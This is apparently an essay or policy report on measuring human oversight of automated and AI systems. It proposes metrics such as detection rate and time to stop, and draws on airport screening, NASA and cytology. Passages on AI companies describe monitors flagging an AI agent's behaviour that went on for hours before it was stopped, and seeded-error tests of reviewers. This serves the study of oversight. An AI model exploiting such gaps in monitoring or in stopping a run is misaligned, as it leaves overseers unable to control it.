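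An organisation should therefore be judged mainly by the harm it prevents. The radiologist should be judged by what she did with the means the hospital gave her, because the hospital controls most of the four conditions. It decides whether her corrections reach the emergency department, what she can see, how long she works and what it rewards. If the hospital got these right and she still skipped the scan, she is fairly to blame.

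Judging the organisation can't always replace judging the person. The UK's draft guidance on automated decisions expects meaningful human involvement in each case, so a low average error rate wouldn't make up for a decision that nobody considered. An organisation can also be responsible without any particular person in it having to answer for anything. The hospital could prevent this by making its clinical lead answerable for the tool, but only if she receives the figures on missed bleeds and can suspend the tool herself.

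## Which measurements could replace the labels?

The hospital's clinical lead can answer for its AI tool only if somebody counts how many bleeds the tool misses and how many of those the radiologists catch. None of the three labels requires these counts. The hospital could describe its radiologists as "in the loop" for years without knowing whether they corrected one wrong result in ten or nine in ten. It could learn much more by measuring seven things.

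| Criterion | Definition | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget met | Share of cases in which the overseer could notice, judge and act before it was too late | Timed drills and system logs | She may have enough time and not use it |
| Detection rate | Share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches | Seeded-error tests and careful second reviews | Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
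| False override rate | Share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes or blocks | Second reviews of overrides; seeded correct cases | Reviewers may disagree about what was correct |
| Time to stop the system | Time from the first sign of a fault until the system can do no more harm | Unannounced drills and incident logs | Real incidents are messier than drills |
| Independent evidence | Share of cases in which the overseer has relevant facts that the system did not produce | Inspection of a sample of case files | She may not read them |
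| Cases per overseer | Number of cases per hour or shift, adjusted for difficulty | Staffing records and queue logs | A light load does not guarantee attention |
| Authority used without penalty | Whether justified overrides take effect and cost the overseer nothing | Tracing overrides; comparing pay, ratings and extra work | Informal pressure leaves few records |

The detection rate and the false override rate measure how well the overseer judges, but neither means much alone. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which people can fail either by missing a signal or by reporting one that isn't there. The other five criteria show whether the overseer had a fair chance of succeeding.

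### Measuring the overseer's chances

Organisations can make their response times look better than they are by measuring only part of the response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The time to human review was 18 minutes, but the agent could have gone on causing harm for almost three hours. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore want companies to measure the time until they have dealt with the problem.

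Patent offices provide evidence on cases per overseer. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), they then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Workload also matters within a single shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, reports that airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes, and that the decline in detection then accelerated.

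Authority is harder to measure because it has a technical and a social side. On the technical side, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracing a proposed action from approval to its final effect, to check that a rejection blocks every route to that effect. The author's approval queue failed this audit because rejecting an action did not reliably prevent it. On the social side, *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for AI applications, notes that oversight depends on whether the institution is willing to accept the consequences of an override.

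### An invented comparison

Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 20 of them wrong. The bank can pay for about seven hours of review a day. Officers could approve every decision, at 25 seconds each, or spend four minutes on each of the 100 that look riskiest, which contain 12 of the 20 errors.

With 25 seconds per decision, the officers catch 30% of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs. With four minutes, they catch 75% of the errors in the outputs they review and wrongly change 3% of the correct outputs.

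| | Approve all 1,000 | Review the 100 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 6.9 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Errors caught | 6 | 9 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | About 20 | About 3 |
| Wrong decisions at the end of the day | About 34 | About 14 |
| Overrides as a share of cases reviewed | 2.6% | 12% |

When a human approves every decision, the bank ends up with more wrong decisions than the 20 it would have had with no review. A rule requiring this approval would therefore force the bank to use the worse arrangement.

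The outcome depends partly on how well the bank can identify risky decisions. A random hundred would contain about two errors, so the officers would catch only one or two. They need at least eight errors among the hundred to catch as many as they would under universal approval. If missing an error did more than three times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct decision, universal approval would be better than no review. Targeted review would still be better than universal approval, since it catches more errors and changes fewer correct decisions.

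Eight errors still go through unreviewed, so the bank has to audit a sample of the other 900 decisions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimates that to support a claim that the error rate is below *q*, an organisation needs roughly 3/*q* careful audits that find no errors, or 300 for a limit of 1%. The bank would probably not get 300 clean audits, because its true error rate in this group is about 0.9%, but the errors it found would help it improve the risk ranking.

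Ghanem (2026) predicts a similar result for software security. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, he hypothesizes that when the volume of actions is high, people catch more errors by auditing a sample than by approving each one. He describes an experiment that could refute this hypothesis, but he has not run it.

Buyers also can't tell from a system's accuracy how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same reliability target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

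### Why does the override rate mislead?

Many organisations already record how often people override a system, because they can count overrides without knowing which outputs were wrong. In the invented example, officers who approve everything override 2.6% of decisions. Only six of their 26 overrides correct an error, and the other 20 create one, but the override rate looks almost ideal because the system is wrong 2% of the time.

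Ghanem proposes comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. This would expose an officer who never overrides a system that is sometimes wrong, but these officers would pass easily. The careful reviewers, who override 12% of the time, might look too distrustful of the system even though three quarters of their overrides are right.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that staff at AI companies may intervene because they understand the code an AI system has written, or just because the code failed. The intervention rate is the same in both cases, but only staff who understand the code are likely to notice a fault that causes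 no visible failure.

A sudden change in the override rate is still a useful warning. But to find out why the rate changed, the bank needs cases for which it already knows the right answer.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used such cases for many years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report the item, the screen immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the fake image, because the passenger could also be carrying a real weapon. The machine records whether she catches or misses each fake.

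In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the fakes were also more likely to detect the real items in the covert tests.

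But the projected images were easier to catch than the items in the covert tests, of which screeners caught 79%. A screener who catches 90% of projected weapons will therefore probably miss more than one real weapon in ten.

One reason is that some of the images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that this could undermine the method. Screeners may also come to recognise images they have seen before. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

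They also could not calculate a false alarm rate, which is how often screeners stopped a harmless bag for no good reason. The machines counted the bags screeners rejected, but many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. The data therefore shows only how often screeners missed a fake weapon. A bank could avoid this problem by seeding correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

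The bank's version might be a fictional application from a florist with steady earnings, which the system appears to have refused because of a misread bank statement. If the officer confirms the refusal, she has missed a seeded error. The bank must make sure the test never affects a real customer or account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a test becomes an incident if a failed check can change the live system.

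Seeding also makes errors less rare, which should help against the prevalence effect. With three fictional files among the 100 risky ones, the officer would see about 15 errors a day instead of 12. Seeding would make a much greater difference for somebody who watches a very reliable system and might otherwise go months without seeing an error.

### Why 29 errors?

Suppose the bank wants evidence that an officer catches at least 90% of errors of a certain kind. If her true detection rate were exactly 90%, her chance of catching 29 seeded errors in a row would be:

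*0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, or 4.7%*

A lower detection rate would make the chance even smaller, so if she catches all 29, the bank can reject a rate of 90% or less with 95% confidence. Catching 28 out of 28 would not be quite enough, because 0.9²⁸ is about 5.2%, which is above 5%.

One of NASA's methods for testing people who look for cracks in spacecraft parts also requires 29 flawed specimens. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Forsyth, Suits and colleagues, 2023) explains that inspections of critical parts must achieve a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. According to AFGROW, a reference on damage to aircraft structures, this kind of test uses only cracks of the size in question. A bank should likewise use errors of similar difficulty, since catching 29 obvious mistakes is little evidence that someone would catch subtle ones.

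If the officer misses one error, she has to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same claim. Even an officer who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so the bank should not treat a failed test as proof that an officer catches fewer than 90% of errors.

Comparing one officer with another takes more cases. At the airport, Buser and colleagues needed about 100 fake images per screener for a rough comparison, as long as the images were hard enough. For results that have consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a higher standard of reliability, which required 214 images on average. The strictest standard required 481 images.

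A bank that seeds three files a day could reach 29 in ten working days. This would take about 12 minutes of the officer's time each day, and somebody would also have to write convincing files. NASA considers it too burdensome to test every inspector for every job, so it publishes standard sizes for the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors might miss. Engineers can then design a part to survive a crack of that size. A bank could similarly test a group of officers, find out which errors most of them miss, and build automatic checks for those errors.

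### Who measures oversight already?

Some regulators have long measured human reviewers' performance, but mostly where people examine something themselves instead of checking a machine's decision. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores on fake images fall below a threshold. US clinical laboratories must analyse samples for which only the regulator knows the correct results. They need at least 80% to pass in bacteriology, and they fail any test they skip, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

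The rules for cytology, in which people examine cells under a microscope for signs of cancer, come closest to a full set of criteria. The text on OMB.report limits each person to 100 slides in 24 hours. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener based on her performance, including the results of a second review of 10% of the cases she called negative. The supervisor must reassess this limit at least every six months. New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a stricter limit of 80 gynaecological slides over at least eight hours, or six minutes per slide.

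Machine assistance has led regulators to raise these limits. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed up to 200 slides a day with a device it approved in 2003, and 170 with another. Two hundred slides in eight hours leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. That pace may be sensible if the machine directs screeners to the right cells, but only testing screeners with the machine can show whether they still find the cancers it misses.

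AI regulators do not yet appear to require anything so specific of human overseers, though proposals have multiplied. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum review load for each person and level of risk. If the load exceeded the limit, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The report also recommends inserting known bad outputs into the approval queue, and comparing what overseers catch under normal pressure with what they catch when they have plenty of time.

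Pistillo and colleagues propose two seeded-error tests for companies that use AI agents to develop new AI. In one, the company plants flaws in the agents' work and reports the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. In the other, agents propose flawed plans for major decisions, such as releasing a model, and the company reports how many of them its managers reject. Apollo Research has tested some of the automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable published test of the human reviewers.

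Another option is the "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" described in *Comprehension Audits*, in which a company takes defects it has discovered and works out who or what reviewed them, how long they went unnoticed and how severe they were. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking how researchers divide their time and how much AI systems help with oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures of this kind. But *Comprehension Audits* observes that neither has proposed thresholds at which its figures would trigger limits, so a company could report worse oversight every quarter without changing anything.

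European proposals are mostly closer to a checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, such as assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. This would save money, but a clear result can also be wrong. It would be better to decide which systems need experiments based on how much harm they could do.

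### Gaming and missing answers

People whose pay or licence depends on a number have a reason to raise it without improving their work. Managers can choose easy errors for the test, and officers can warn each other about the florist's file. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on fake images, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the fakes look like. People also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real performance.

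The bank can make the measurements harder to game by having an outside body write the seeded files and replace them often. Ghanem advises treating test cases as sensitive, because an attacker who learns them can prepare for them. The bank can also run covert tests like those at the airport, which showed that the fake images overstated the screeners' performance. Reviewers could still game the measurements, but they would have to read the files to beat a good seeded-error test.

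A more serious problem is that many real decisions, including the plumber's refusal, have no known answer, unlike seeded errors. Complaints are a poor substitute, because people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences. *Counting the Bandages* planned to compare seeded errors with natural ones but found no natural errors to check.

Reid and colleagues suggest giving someone enough time and resources to evaluate past cases, and using the result as the reference. This works for a misread bank statement but less well for fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, as *How to Test for Compliance* notes. If two experienced officers disagree about whether a refusal was fair, a detection rate measures only how often the reviewer agrees with the officer the bank chose as the reference. The bank should then report the disagreement rather than a single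 percentage that hides it.

### Rare catastrophes

Average detection rates are least useful for the most serious errors. An overseer would have to catch 299 seeded errors without missing one to support a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Even that result would be little evidence that the overseer could catch a kind of disaster nobody had thought to include in the test.

The invented comparison has the same limitation, because it counts all errors equally. Suppose one of the eight errors outside the risky hundred would ruin a customer's business, while the others would cost a few euros each. Officers who had to approve everything might have caught it, but the targeted reviewers could not have. A low estimated risk therefore doesn't justify skipping review if the worst possible outcome is terrible.

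Organisations can partly deal with this by recording the severity of errors as well as their number. *Queue & AI* (2026) notes that careful reviewers may catch the worst errors first, which would make the missed errors less severe on average. The missed errors could also be more severe on average, since reviewers may not recognise an unfamiliar disaster. For harms that an organisation can't tolerate even once, it should rely mainly on hard limits and on drills that measure how quickly people can stop the system. It should keep both even if its reviewers are good at detecting everyday mistakes.

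### Watching the people who watch

The logs that help show whether an officer really reviewed a case also record her working day in detail. If she knows that her manager sees every pause, she may avoid difficult cases that would make her figures look worse.

This is a good reason to restrict how employers use the data, but a weak reason not to collect any. The bank can judge the arrangement by its officers' combined results, which requires fewer seeded errors per officer and directs attention to things the bank controls, such as workload. It can delete the detailed logs after each audit. If it wants to retrain or dismiss an officer because of her detection rate, Buser and colleagues' results suggest that it needs to base the decision on hundreds of tests rather than one bad week.

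### When accuracy is not the point

A detection rate cannot show whether a person served the other purposes that Crootof and colleagues identify, such as protecting dignity. A defendant, for example, may want a judge to hear her explanation even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

This objection is right, and it limits what the criteria can replace. If a rule is meant to give people a hearing, a system with no human in it breaks the rule, however accurate it is. But a human approval that takes 25 seconds doesn't give them a hearing either. A court or a hospital can measure some of what these people want, such as whether they spoke to someone with the authority to change the outcome and whether that person answered their arguments. It should keep these measures separate from accuracy, so that a good score on one isn't used to excuse a failure on the other.

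### The case for keeping the labels

A rule such as "no refusal takes effect until a person approves it" has advantages that no set of measurements can match. It applies from the first day, before there are any results to measure, and the bank's staff can understand it without a statistician. The plumber can use it too, because the bank has broken the rule in his case if nobody looked at his file. He could hardly prove that the officers' detection rate that month was 84% instead of 90%, and even if he did, the bank might answer that 84% was still good.

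Measurement is also harder for small organisations. A lender that reviews ten refusals a week and seeds one error among them would need more than six months to reach 29 seeded errors. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that uncertain and expensive testing could stop small businesses from using AI. The threshold would also have to be chosen. NASA's 90% is a convention for finding cracks, so a legislature would have to decide for itself what share of wrongful refusals a bank may miss, and companies would lobby over the figure.

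Clear lines are most valuable where lawmakers don't want to weigh pros and cons case by case. Few people would accept a machine's decision to launch a nuclear weapon because the machine had passed a test with 95% confidence. The same may be true of some decisions to imprison someone or remove a child from its parents.

But labels have these advantages only when the law defines them. California's ban on denials of care by software is a clear rule, but "human oversight" and "in the loop" have too many meanings to work as one. People can also follow a clear rule without serving its purpose, as the doctors who reportedly signed Cigna's denials in batches may have done. Baum and Laux defend precise labels, but they acknowledge in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that their taxonomy "clarifies structure" and doesn't guarantee that anyone meets the standards for good oversight.

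The law could use both labels and measurements. A label would determine what happens when nobody responds, and who is entitled to a human decision. The measurements would determine whether an organisation may claim that its reviewers make the system safer. If a bank's officers caught only 30% of errors, the law could still require them to sign every refusal, but the bank could not cite their signatures as evidence that its decisions were sound. A small lender could rely mostly on tests by the system's provider, and run a short test to check that its own staff do about as well.
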